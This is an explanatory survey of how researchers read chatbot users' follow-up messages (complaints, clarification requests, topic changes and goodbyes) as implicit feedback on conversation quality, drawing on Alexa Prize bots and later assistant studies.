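# Implicit user feedback in open-domain chatbots: what complaints, topic switches and stop requests reveal about conversation quality

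## Why judge a chatbot by what its users say next?

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject, with no fixed task to complete. Users often react to its replies by asking what it meant, complaining that it is repeating itself, asking to change the subject, or saying goodbye. Researchers call these reactions implicit user feedback because they show how the user took a reply without anyone having to ask. Star ratings and thumbs-down buttons collect explicit feedback. Much of the early work on implicit feedback in open-domain chat came out of the Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon launched in 2016. Researchers now apply the same idea to general-purpose assistants.

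Researchers study these remarks because conversation quality is hard to measure in open-domain chatbots. A program that gives out bus times is easy to grade, since the caller either learns when the bus leaves or does not. Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, trace this kind of scoring, by task success and length of dialogue, back to the 1990s. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, describe chatbots as having no explicit goal beyond an interesting or enjoyable conversation, so there is no task success to count. They did treat the number of turns as a sign of engagement, but acknowledged that a conversation can also run long because the bot keeps misunderstanding and the user keeps rephrasing. From a random sample, they judged this effect negligible.

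Another approach, borrowed from machine translation and text summarisation, is to have the chatbot write the next line of a recorded conversation and count how many words that line shares with what the human speaker said at that point. BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known scores of this kind. They assume that good answers resemble one another, which is often untrue in conversation. Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, give the example of a user who asks what the bot thinks of Barack Obama. Hundreds of replies would be reasonable, and one that shares no words with the recorded reply may be better than it. Venkatesh and colleagues cite work from 2016 in which such scores had weak or no correlation with human judgements. Eskenazi and colleagues recount that in ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, one team led on every automatic measure, but the human judges gave the prize to another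 team that had only just reached the final.

### The Alexa Prize

The remaining option is to ask people, which the Alexa Prize did on a large scale. When an Alexa owner said "let's chat", Amazon's software connected them to one of the competing bots at random, without naming it. They talked for as long as they liked and said "stop" to leave. A voice then asked them to rate how they felt about speaking with the bot again, from one to five stars, and invited a spoken comment. According to Ram and colleagues, users talked with the bots for more than 40,000 hours in the first year.

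These were volunteers who called from home for their own reasons, some wanting facts and others a sympathetic listener. Eskenazi and colleagues argue that this makes them better judges than crowd workers, who are paid to finish the dialogue and so let mistakes pass. In their example, a paid user asks a restaurant system for Eritrean food, hears it confirm "any kind of food", and answers yes. They contrast this with a real user who protests, though they had to write that protest themselves.

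Speech from people using a chatbot at home can be hard to interpret. The Stanford AI Lab, whose bot Chirpy Cardinal came second in the 2019–20 round, describes background noise, several people talking at once, and speech recognition errors. The teams never heard the audio and received only text from Amazon's recogniser. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes this text as all lower case and without punctuation, so a reader can't tell whether a bare "what" meant the speaker was puzzled or delighted. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, examined 100 randomly chosen exchanges with Chirpy Cardinal and found that in 22 of them the gist of the user's latest utterance was unclear even to the human annotator.

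### The trouble with ratings

Many users never rate their conversations. Ratings were optional in the Alexa Prize, and Venkatesh and colleagues counted millions of conversations but only hundreds of thousands of ratings. The share of conversations rated varied by bot, and *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) reports ratings for "a large fraction" of one bot's conversations in the 2018 round. A spoken request for a rating at the end of a conversation is harder to ignore than a button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers using Cider Chat, a coding assistant, clicked a thumb on about 200 of some 36,000 turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%. "I don't give AI feedback", says one participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people withhold it. Asking more often would not help much, because frequent surveys annoy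 people, as Kim, Levy and Liu point out in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020).

The ratings that do arrive differ a great deal from person to person. Across the first year's bots their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.5 stars. It could hardly exceed 2, which is what half ones and half fives would give. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that one user may award five stars because the bot was funny while another finds it ignorant. The wording of the request matters too. The public's average was 3.0, but users whom Amazon had recruited to judge how engaging the bots were gave 2.4. When the same researchers trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the user's rating, its predictions reached a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the real ones. (Rank correlation measures how far two lists put the same items in the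 same order, from −1 for exact reversal through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order throughout.)

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examines how far a single user rating can be trusted. It uses 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films with Gunrock, the bot that won the 2018 competition, so neither the choice of bot nor the length could explain a difference in score. Users gave five stars to 44.0% of the conversations and one star to 10.7%. An expert read 50 of the five-star conversations and gave 27 of them four stars or lower. In one five-star conversation, the user names the Harry Potter films, the bot asks for the title again, the user repeats it, and the bot replies that it doesn't know a film by that name. The conversation moves on to superheroes, the bot also fails to recognize "super man", and the user breaks off with "stop i gotta go".

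Liang and colleagues also had two experts compare about 400 pairs of conversations and pick the one after which a user would be more likely to come back. The experts agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they disagreed with the users' own ratings on roughly a third of the pairs. When those ratings differed by one star, the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, which is close to chance. When one conversation had one star and the other had five, they still preferred the one-star conversation in 15.7% of pairs.

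Liang and colleagues treat all this as noise in the ratings, which in effect sides with the experts over the users. But the user in the Harry Potter conversation took part in it, and may have found the mishearing funny or given a high rating out of kindness. A reader of the transcript cannot know, and Kim and colleagues found that outside annotators guess users' ratings poorly. The sample also leaves out everyone who quit before the tenth turn, so the 44.0% may make the bot look better than it was. Whether the users or the experts are right, a developer who searches only the low-rated conversations for the bot's mistakes will miss the mishearing.

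The noise matters much less when comparing whole systems, because it averages out. In the first year, the ranking of the bots by public ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by Amazon employees who had volunteered as judges. But to repair a bot, a developer needs to know which reply went wrong, and one score for a whole conversation does not identify it. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), a thesis from the early Alexa Prize years, warns that nobody can apply a rating uniformly to all segments of a conversation. If a user chats happily for eight turns, hears something insulting in the ninth and leaves two stars, the rating does not show which turn was at fault.

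### Feedback that nobody asked for

Search engines have long used clicks as feedback, and shopping and film recommenders have learned from what people bought or browsed. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to Alexa's ordinary assistant, which plays songs and switches on lights. Their signs of an unhappy user include stopping or cancelling, talking over the reply, leaving before the task is done, opening the next request with "no" or "I said", showing frustration, and rephrasing the same request. Such evidence requires no effort from users and is available at scale, but Park and colleagues concede that it is noisy.

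Some of these signs are in the user's words and others are in behaviour. A screen allows more behaviour to be recorded, although clicks, the main signal in search, are rare in chat. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tested mouse movement and gaze. Crowd workers put questions to two language models side by side and marked the answer they preferred. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where they were looking. A model given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With mouse and gaze data it reached 64%. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, especially on long answers, probably because people have to scroll to read them. Kim and colleagues combined tone of voice with the user's words to estimate satisfaction in Alexa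 Prize conversations.

Users' words have two advantages over all of these. They often name the fault, and they usually come right after the reply that caused it. Paranjape and colleagues give an invented example of a Chirpy Cardinal conversation in which the bot steers from *The Matrix* to Keanu Reeves, and the user asks to talk about something else. Later, after a remark about purring cats, the user tells the bot that it is "not very smart". A rating at the end would not separate these two moments. The example closes with "i want to stop talking", which is harder to interpret because every conversation has to end.

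Users' next messages are also available far more often than button ratings. In the Cider Chat study, users gave thumbs ratings in 2% of conversations, whereas about 67% of conversations included a next user message. The remaining third had only one user message. Few turns expressed a strong reaction, however, with only about 0.2% extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. Praise is scarce in general-purpose chat as well. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. The next message is therefore better evidence of trouble than of success, and most of the research looks for dissatisfaction.

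### Judging a reply with and without the user's reaction

Eskenazi and colleagues tested whether seeing the next utterance helps people judge a reply. They drew 30 exchanges from each of four datasets. DSTC-1 and DSTC-2 come from automated systems for bus times and restaurants. DailyDialog and Switchboard contain conversations between people, so one speaker was treated as the system. Each exchange consisted of the conversation so far, a reply, and what the other party said next. Four raters scored every reply from 1 to 5, once without seeing the next utterance and once with it. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters.

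| Dataset | Agreement without the next utterance | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| DSTC-1 (bus times) | 0.359 | 0.616 |
| DSTC-2 (restaurants) | 0.487 | 0.593 |
| DailyDialog | 0.196 | 0.287 |
| Switchboard | 0.172 | 0.348 |

Agreement rose in all four. After the raters saw the reaction, their scores for the reply were lower in 35.0% of cases, higher in 18.6% and the same in 46.3%. In one example, a speaker asked how hard a planned climb would be and got a sensible answer, which earned a 5. The speaker then asked, "What did you do last week?", and the score fell to 3. In another, a bus system answered a caller with what looked like an irrelevant usage tip. The caller, apparently content, named a street, and the score rose from 2 to 5.

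These results call for caution, partly because the raters were the four co-authors, who had a hypothesis to confirm. Their task also changed, since they gave their own opinion of the reply when they couldn't see the next utterance but reported what the user seemed to think when they could. Raters can agree more easily about a user's opinion when the user has just expressed it, so part of the gain may come from the change of task. "Overrating" is also the right word only if the user's view is the standard, as the paper argues. None of the datasets contains an open-domain chatbot. The two closest in subject matter stayed below 0.35 even with the reaction in view, which suggests that reactions in free conversation are harder to interpret than a caller's "Not Forbes and Shady!"

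The same researchers then trained simple word-counting software on part of a set of 1,250 exchanges from the bus system to reproduce the scores experts had given after seeing the user's next utterance. The software got 60.3% right using only that utterance, 55.7% using only the system's reply, and 47.5% using only the preceding turn. Combining the reply and the next utterance raised this to 65.8%, and adding the preceding turn did not improve it. The next utterance was bound to help because the experts had based their scores on it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) avoids this circularity by using users' own reports as the truth, and still finds dissatisfaction detectable "to some extent" from what they say next.

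### How to grade a detector

A detector is software that decides whether a user's utterance expresses dissatisfaction. Evaluating one takes some care because most utterances don't. Suppose 50 of 1,000 utterances are complaints, and a detector flags 60 utterances, 40 of which are complaints. Its precision, the share of flagged utterances that are complaints, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of complaints that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

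Plain accuracy would be 97% for this detector, only slightly above the 95% for a program that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on complaints and the recall on everything else, is about 89% for the detector and 50% for the program that never flags anything.

Most detectors give each utterance a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which an utterance is flagged as a complaint. Lowering the threshold catches more complaints but usually raises more false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds as a single number, with a maximum of 1. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of complaints in the data, known as the base rate, which is 0.05 in the example. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore a strong result if 1% of utterances are complaints, but no better than guessing if half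 are.

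## Which utterances count as signs of dissatisfaction?

The rate of complaints depends on what researchers count as a complaint. Some count only remarks about the bot's mistakes, while others also include expressions of boredom, goodbyes or a bare "no".

### Complaints to a voice chatbot

See and Manning studied the part of Chirpy Cardinal that chatted about users' daily lives, including their plans, families, food and feelings. A neural language model generated most of that part's replies. The researchers defined eight types of dissatisfied utterance and used software to estimate how often each occurred among 393,841 user responses to the model.

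| Type | What the user expresses | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The bot's meaning isn't clear | "what do you mean" | 2.28% |
| Misheard | The bot misheard, misunderstood or ignored the user | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% |
| Repetition | The bot has repeated itself | "you already said that" | 0.03% |
| Criticism | A low opinion of the bot | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% |
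| Privacy | The bot has become too personal | "none of your business" | 0.11% |
| Offensive | Obscene or offensive words or topics | "will you talk dirty" | 1.54% |
| Negative navigation | A wish to leave the topic | "change the subject" | 0.59% |
| Stop | A wish to end the conversation | "i have to go bye bye" | 3.68% |
| Any of these | | | 11.56% |

A separate classifier produced each row, so the figures don't add up as true counts would. The figure for "any of these" is higher than the sum of the eight types, 9.03%, which would be impossible if they were true counts. Some types are also very rare, with repetition accounting for about 120 utterances in the whole collection.

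When Chirpy Cardinal recognised one of the types on this list, it took a matching action, such as apologising, switching topic or ending the conversation. A bot has to act on a goodbye whether or not the user is annoyed, so Stop belongs on such a list. See and Manning also counted Stop as a sign of dissatisfaction, because they thought it strongly suggested a recent bad reply.

The Privacy and Offensive categories depend a good deal on the user. Some people answered ordinary questions about their day with suspicion ("are you spying on me"), while others confided in the bot. People who talk dirty to a chatbot may only be curious about how it will respond.

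### Boredom and interest

Users can also lose interest without complaining about anything. Liang, Liang and Yu (2021), in *HERALD*, set out to detect disengagement, which they define through the user's willingness to go on talking. They read conversations with Gunrock, the ConvAI2 contestants, Google's Meena and Facebook's Blender, and sorted the disengaged responses into four groups:

- complaints about the bot's replies, such as "You already asked me that" or "You're dumb"
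- dislike of the current topic, such as "I don't like music. It's boring"
- requests to end the topic or the conversation, such as "Let's talk about something else"
- answers that end flatly, such as "I don't know", "No. I have not" or "Yeah. Okay"

Counting flat answers greatly raises the base rate. In spoken conversations with Gunrock, the rules for flat answers matched 20.13% of turns, more than twice as many as the other three groups combined. In the typed ConvAI2 conversations they matched only 4.86%, perhaps because people answer more briefly aloud. The rules also seem too broad. Two co-authors labelled 2,831 Gunrock turns by hand and judged 18% disengaged for any reason, less than the flat-answer rules alone matched.

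Other categories cover both interest and loss of interest. In *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, Hao Fang describes Sounding Board, the bot that won the first Alexa Prize, and defines twelve "conversation acts" for its users. Six come in pairs: interested or not interested in the content, positive or negative about the content, and positive or negative about the bot. The others include accepting a topic, rejecting one, and going along with the conversation without objecting.

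Fang distinguishes dissatisfaction with the subject from dissatisfaction with the bot. Annotators read 330 distinct responses to facts, jokes and news items that Sounding Board had presented. They judged that 29% showed no interest in discussing the item and 15% expressed a negative opinion of it, but only 3% expressed a negative opinion of the bot or its makers. These are shares of distinct utterances, so they don't measure how often users said each thing. They suggest that a classifier trained on any negative remark would mostly learn to detect dissatisfaction with the content.

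The same problem arose around 2000 with a Swedish system that helped people look for apartments. In *Positive and Negative User Feedback in a Spoken Dialogue Corpus*, Bell and Gustafson labelled user feedback as positive or negative, as explicit or implicit, and as showing either attention or an attitude. One user, told that a building dated from 1997, said "Ouch!" and asked for one from the 19th century. Another, told about a tiled bathroom, replied "that's not quite what I asked about". Both remarks count as negative attitudes, but the first user was expressing a taste in buildings, while the second was telling the system that it had misunderstood.

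### Errors and corrections

In *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023) first looked for the system's mistakes and then at how people responded to them. They read 1,200 dialogues from six collections, four of which contain conversations between people, with one speaker treated as the system. In these they found 79 errors and five kinds of response. The user might repeat or rephrase the request ("Actually, I wanted ..."), point out the error and correct it ("No. I wanted you to ..."), point it out without correcting it ("You're wrong"), ask for clarification ("Are you sure?"), or ignore the error and continue ("Okay. Let's leave it like that").

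Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, adapted this list to conversations with 25 language models. They kept the first four classes, all negative, and added one for positive feedback, such as "Thank you!" They dropped "ignore and continue" because the user's words then contain no feedback. Readers can recognise it only if they already know the previous reply was wrong, and nobody had marked the errors in their data.

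That decision follows from their rule that a label must rest on the text itself, without "complex subjective interpretation". They therefore call such remarks explicit feedback, although nobody asked the user for a judgement. After removing offensive and non-English conversations from a sample of 300, they found 101 instances of feedback in the remaining 223: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 complaints without a correction and 9 positive remarks. Some disagreement remained when a second annotator labelled part of the sample. The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.65 on whether feedback was present, and they chose the same class in 79% of the cases where both saw feedback.

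The table compares these schemes. A dash means a scheme has no dedicated class for that kind of utterance. The last column covers two schemes because they differ only in the final two rows.

| What the user does | See and Manning | HERALD | Fang | Petrak and colleagues; Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the bot meant | Clarification | Complaint | Confusion | Ask for clarification |
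| Corrects the bot | Misheard | Complaint | – | Make aware with correction |
| Says the bot isn't listening | Misheard | Complaint | – | Make aware without correction |
| Rephrases the request without comment | – | – | – | Repeat or rephrase |
| Says the bot is repeating itself | Repetition | Complaint | Duplicated content | Make aware without correction |
| Insults the bot | Criticism | Complaint | Negative to bot | – |
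| Objects to a personal question | Privacy | – | – | – |
| Makes an obscene remark | Offensive | – | Sensitive question | – |
| Shows dislike of the topic | – | Dislike of topic | Not interested in, or negative to, content | – |
| Asks to change the subject | Negative navigation | Request to end topic | Reject or propose topic | – |
| Asks to end the conversation | Stop | Request to end conversation | Exit request | – |
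| Gives a flat answer | – | Flat ending | Uncertain, for "I don't know" | – |
| Lets an error pass | – | – | – | Ignore and continue (Petrak only) |
| Praises the reply | – | – | Positive to content or bot | Positive feedback (Don-Yehiya only) |

The gaps in each scheme reflect its setting. Someone who patiently rephrases a question three times fits none of See and Manning's eight types, although rephrasing is the most common feedback in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample. Their scheme has no category for someone who gets bored and leaves. Boredom matters much more when a chatbot's only job is to be good company than when it is fixing a spreadsheet.

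Three studies use the label "clarification" to mean different things, so their clarification rates are not directly comparable. See and Manning use it when the user did not understand the bot. Petrak and colleagues' example, "Are you sure?", expresses doubt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use it for requests for detail that the reply should have contained, and they place it between praise and complaint because the user evidently thinks the model was on the right track.

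### What newer schemes add

Classification schemes from 2025 and 2026 often separate what users do from why they do it and how they feel. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) sorted the requests in 1,193 public conversations with assistants into 57 types. Feedback on the system's reply belongs to a broad group called meta-conversation. They classify only the observable action and leave satisfaction to a separate analysis. For example, they count a message that reports the error "I get now" and asks for a revised script as a request for an "error solution", grouped with calculations and logic puzzles. The message might equally be a complaint about the first script.

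*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) draws on that work for a shorter list of feedback labels. The list includes explicit praise, explicit criticism ("that was too long"), requests to try again and requests to continue. It also has separate labels for asking for a clarification and giving one, which is useful because a user who can't follow the bot has a different problem from a user who has to explain what they meant. The paper records emotions such as anger and joy separately.

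*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) separates the sign of trouble from its cause. It covers about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, 49.7% of which contained some friction, defined broadly to include any difficulty or misalignment. The coding records the kind of friction, its cause, how the user responded, and whether the user and Claude made progress afterwards. The cause may be an invented fact in Claude's reply or a vague request from the user.

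*MIMESIS* (2026) treats some of the same remarks as uncooperative behaviour by the user. Its purpose is to build simulated users, including difficult ones, for training AI agents. Its thirteen categories include impatience, with examples such as "wrong" and "still bad", and "moving goalposts", where the user adds requirements after the assistant has met the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would count "wrong" as feedback on the model, but a reader can't tell from the word alone whether the model or the user is being unreasonable.

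*TRACE* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, combines remarks with events outside the text. A thumbs-down, a failed tool or an abandoned session gets a weight of 1.0, while signs that require interpretation, such as rephrasing or an abrupt change of topic, get 0.8 or 0.5. The system multiplies each weight by its confidence in the sign and investigates the session if the highest result reaches 0.7. Because the results are not added up, signs with a weight of 0.5 can't trigger an investigation by themselves, however many there are.

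### How much to infer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' rule keeps annotators close to a message's wording. *Beyond Fluent Responses* instead relies on users' own reports and counts any message that follows a reply reported as dissatisfying, whatever the message contains. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, received one, and answered "SHORTER". The message doesn't mention a fault, but the user had marked the reply as unsatisfactory. This definition is based on the user's own view, but it includes messages in which no reader could find any sign of displeasure.

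*Reading Between the Lines* labels programmers' messages to a coding assistant as satisfied, unsatisfied or "cannot judge". Moving smoothly to the next step ("Perfect, now can you add comments to that function?") counts as satisfied. Annotators may also look at the assistant's next reply, on the assumption that an apology probably means the user had complained. Relying on this is risky, because an assistant can apologise to someone who wasn't complaining. An unrelated new question is labelled "cannot judge", whereas TRACE treats an abrupt change of topic as a sign that the user may have given up.

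Schemes also differ in how many labels one utterance can have. Sounding Board's users often did several things in one utterance, as in "this is boring how about we talk about cats", which shows a lack of interest, criticises the content and proposes a topic. Fang allows all three labels. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classes plus one for no feedback, and give each message a single label. This loses little in their data, because only 5 of their 443 messages fitted more than one kind of feedback. One was "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which they read as praise followed by negative feedback. A single label would lose more in speech like the remark about cats.

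### Hard cases

See and Manning give "what do you mean stop" as an example of an utterance that counts as both Clarification and Stop. Without punctuation, it could come from a confused user who wants to leave or from one who is puzzled by the word "stop". Ending the conversation would be appropriate only in the first case.

In another case, a bot asks whether the user would like not to work, and the user answers, "Yes. my job is boring. I have to work with mail". A rule that looks for "boring" would flag this as dislike of the topic. HERALD makes an exception because the user agrees with the bot and volunteers more information.

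A plain "no" is harder to classify. When users are asked about films they've watched recently, HERALD labels the reply "No. I have not" as disengaged, but not "No. Have you?", because the question keeps the conversation going. Bell and Gustafson would count neither as feedback, since they labelled "no" only when it expressed disagreement or displeasure, not when it answered the system's question. Their approach seems fairer to someone who hasn't seen a film lately, although HERALD's may catch more boredom. Sounding Board interpreted "no" according to the bot's question, so it could mean turning down a topic or disputing a claim.

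Disagreement also isn't a clear sign of dissatisfaction, because a user chatting for pleasure may enjoy arguing about films. Suppose the bot calls a film dull and the user replies, "I disagree, the movie was fantastic". Fang's scheme separates disagreement from negative comments, and this comment about the film is positive. The reply fits none of See and Manning's eight types. An annotator using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' classes might label it a correction, but only by treating the bot's opinion as a mistake.

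The schemes conflict most directly over follow-up requests and questions. Liu, Zhang and Choi take "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot did not fully satisfy the user. Fang takes a question about the content as a sign that the user is going along with the conversation. Both readings make sense in context, since a plot without labels is unfinished and a question about a news story shows interest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a case in between. After a model explained that it was an AI system trained on text, the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Their software marked this as a request for clarification. The researchers had considered it a new request, but conceded that the first answer might have left something out.

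Some corrections state a preference that the user had not mentioned before. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' definitions, this is a correction. The study removes such cases from its training data by asking a language model whether the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. That makes sense for improving a model's answers in general, but someone measuring how this conversation went would want to keep the remark, because the recipe was no use to the user.

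### Why sentiment is not enough

See and Manning considered using sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive and negative, to detect dissatisfaction in Chirpy Cardinal, but decided against it. People sometimes have to express negative feelings to answer a question honestly, and sentiment classifiers tend not to distinguish feelings about the conversation from feelings about other things.

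Their paper illustrates both problems with one exchange. The bot asks how the user is doing, and the user replies, "ok but my cat threw up on the couch". This is bad news, but nothing is wrong with the conversation yet. The bot then asks whether the user got a new cat, and the user says "what". That word is a complaint with no obvious sentiment, much like "SHORTER". *Beyond Fluent Responses* explains that satisfaction depends on whether the user's needs, goals or preferences have been met, and a person can report that they haven't without showing any feeling.

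Strong feeling and dissatisfaction sometimes go together. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which classifies people's messages to ChatGPT, puts frustration and dissatisfaction in a single class, with examples such as "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong". Messages in this class were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue.

Across 41,076 rated conversations with Sounding Board in Fang's data, the share of turns expressing a negative opinion of the content had a correlation of only −0.03 with the user's star rating. For turns showing no interest in discussing the content, the correlation was −0.17. Both correlations are weak, and the comparison is rough because the software that labelled the turns was unreliable. It chose correctly among three options 75% of the time for opinion and 58% for interest. But the larger correlation came from the less accurate labels, so labelling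 errors probably don't explain the gap. Fang gives "that's sad" as an example of a harmless negative comment, which a user might say about a news story while still wanting to hear the rest.

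## When does changing the subject or saying goodbye mean something went wrong?

Goodbyes and changes of subject are harder to interpret than insults, because they also happen in conversations that are going well. See and Manning count stop requests as a sign of dissatisfaction, even though every user has to leave at some point. This choice strongly affects their results, because Stop is the most common of their eight types of dissatisfaction, at 3.68% of responses, and makes up about two fifths of the sum of the eight rates.

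### What a stop rate measures

If every conversation ends with exactly one stop request, the stop rate (the share of user turns that are stop requests) is 1 divided by the average number of user turns per conversation. A bot whose conversations average 10 user turns has a stop rate of 10%, and one whose conversations average 25 has a rate of 4%. The second bot's lower rate shows only that its conversations are longer, not that it annoys people less often.

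Conversation length does indicate something about quality. Microsoft used it as the main measure of success for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) report an average of 23 turns per session in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, but they also explain how the measure can mislead. A bot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation while making the user less likely to return, and a useful skill can shorten one because the user gets what they wanted sooner. Zhou and colleagues average over one to six months of use to limit such effects. Paranjape and colleagues found that Chirpy Cardinal's ratings rose with the number of turns and then fell, possibly because the bot ran out of new things to talk about.

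Developers can learn more from where stop requests occur than from the overall rate. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 20,000 user turns, of which 1,000 (5%) are stop requests. If 2,000 of those turns come straight after a joke and 300 of them are stop requests, the stop rate is 15% after jokes and 3.9% (700 out of 18,000) elsewhere. The overall rate can't reveal a problem with the jokes, because it would still be 5% if the same number of users had left after some other kind of reply. The comparison also has to account for timing, since jokes told late in a conversation will come before many goodbyes however funny they are.

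See and Manning's 3.68% stop rate needs the same kind of comparison, because it covers only responses to the neural model, and the rest of Chirpy Cardinal had its own stop rate. If goodbyes were spread evenly across all turns, conversations averaging 27 user turns would produce a rate of about 3.68%. The model drove people away only to the extent that its rate exceeded the rate elsewhere in the bot. See and Manning also find that users are more likely to leave after some kinds of bad reply than others, which is better evidence than the overall rate.

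Users sometimes ask to stop for reasons other than a bad reply. Alexa owners often asked the chatbot to play music or adjust a device in their home, apparently without realising that they had left the ordinary assistant. Chirpy Cardinal told them that they were talking to a socialbot and reminded them how to exit, so those who then said "stop" were following its instructions.

### Leaving without a word

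The assumption of one stop request per conversation suits voice chatbots reasonably well, because Alexa Prize users had to say "stop" or something like it to end the conversation, unless they walked away. It suits text chatbots less well, because users can close the window without typing a stop request.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often users say goodbye in text. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and found none in most conversations. At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008. The share was 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study of loneliness.

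Some users leave without saying goodbye. If a share f of conversations contains a goodbye and the average conversation length is T, the stop rate is f/T. The rate can therefore rise because conversations have become shorter or because more users say goodbye, and neither change necessarily reflects dissatisfaction.

People who said goodbye also tended to have talked for longer. Each additional message raised the odds of a farewell by about 4% in Flourish and 1% in the other two collections, and more than half of highly engaged conversations contained one. The method may explain part of this, since the search covered every user message and longer conversations have more places for a match. But the pattern is plausible, because people say goodbye to someone they have been talking to and are less likely to do so with a program they gave up on after two messages. A typed goodbye may therefore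 be weak evidence that the conversation went well, which is the opposite of how See and Manning interpret a spoken one. The lack of a goodbye is also hard to interpret, because users can leave without one whether they got a good answer or lost patience.

### Three ways to change the subject

The clearest topic switches are requests. Chirpy Cardinal detected them with handwritten patterns, which Paranjape and colleagues chose because they rarely produced false positives. The patterns covered requests that named a subject ("stop talking about minecraft"), requests that referred to the current one ("could you change the subject"), and some that referred to none ("i don't want to chat any more"). The last kind is hard to distinguish from a stop request. Users could also reject one topic and propose another in the same message, as in "i don't want to talk about movies any more let's chat about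 you", where the user evidently wanted to keep talking to the bot.

In HERALD, Liang and colleagues put topic-switch and stop requests in one group, which matched 5.20% of turns in spoken conversations with Gunrock and 2.92% in the typed ConvAI2 conversations. These figures don't show how many of those users were leaving and how many were asking for something better to talk about, which a developer would want to know.

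Speech recognition errors can hide even an explicit request to change the subject. One Gunrock user said "I don't wanna talk about movies anymore", but the recogniser dropped the "don't". HERALD's rules then labelled the turn as engaged, though the leftover "anymore" might have alerted a human reader.

Other users change the subject without asking. Gunrock said it loved movies and asked whether the user was interested in them too. The user replied, "I have a question for you social bot." HERALD failed to flag this reply, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the user disliked the topic. They suggest that a detector should consider what kind of answer the bot's question called for and treat an unexpected answer as probable lack of interest.

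Their interpretation is reasonable, but the user may also have wanted to ask about films or been curious about the bot. HERALD itself treats "No. Have you?" as engaged because the user asks something back. A rule based on unexpected answers would also flag many users whose words the speech recogniser had garbled. The user's next message would probably show which explanation is right, and a detector that runs after the conversation ends could use it.

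A third kind of switch doesn't imply a problem. People finish with one subject and move on to another, as they do with friends. Chirpy Cardinal's conversations touched on an average of 7.5 topics with their own Wikipedia articles, from cats to *The Matrix*. When a user brought up a new one, a component called Acknowledgment could respond with a scripted line, such as a claim to have read a book last year and been unable to put it down. Another component then took over the discussion.

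Paranjape and colleagues compared the use of each component with users' final ratings. Greater use of Acknowledgment was associated with higher ratings. User commands were less favourably associated with ratings than plain statements or yes-answers were. The researchers suggest that people take control when they dislike where a conversation is heading, for instance by ordering a change of topic. These are only correlations, and users who enjoy a conversation have more time to bring up new subjects. Still, they are a reason to distinguish natural topic changes from requests for a new topic.

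To tell whether a change of subject means something went wrong, a detector would need to check whether the user had answered the bot's last question and whether the previous subject had reached some sort of end. Measuring only whether two consecutive messages are about the same thing isn't enough.

### How chatbots act on these signals

A chatbot has to respond before anyone can establish what the user meant. Chirpy Cardinal ended the conversation at once when a user said "stop" or "exit". For vaguer remarks, such as "do you just keep talking" or "what's happening", its Closing Confirmation component asked whether the user wanted to exit, and ended the conversation if they said yes. Asking added a turn, but a wrong guess would have cut off someone who was merely confused. The answer also helps anyone who later labels the conversation, because the user has said what the first remark meant.

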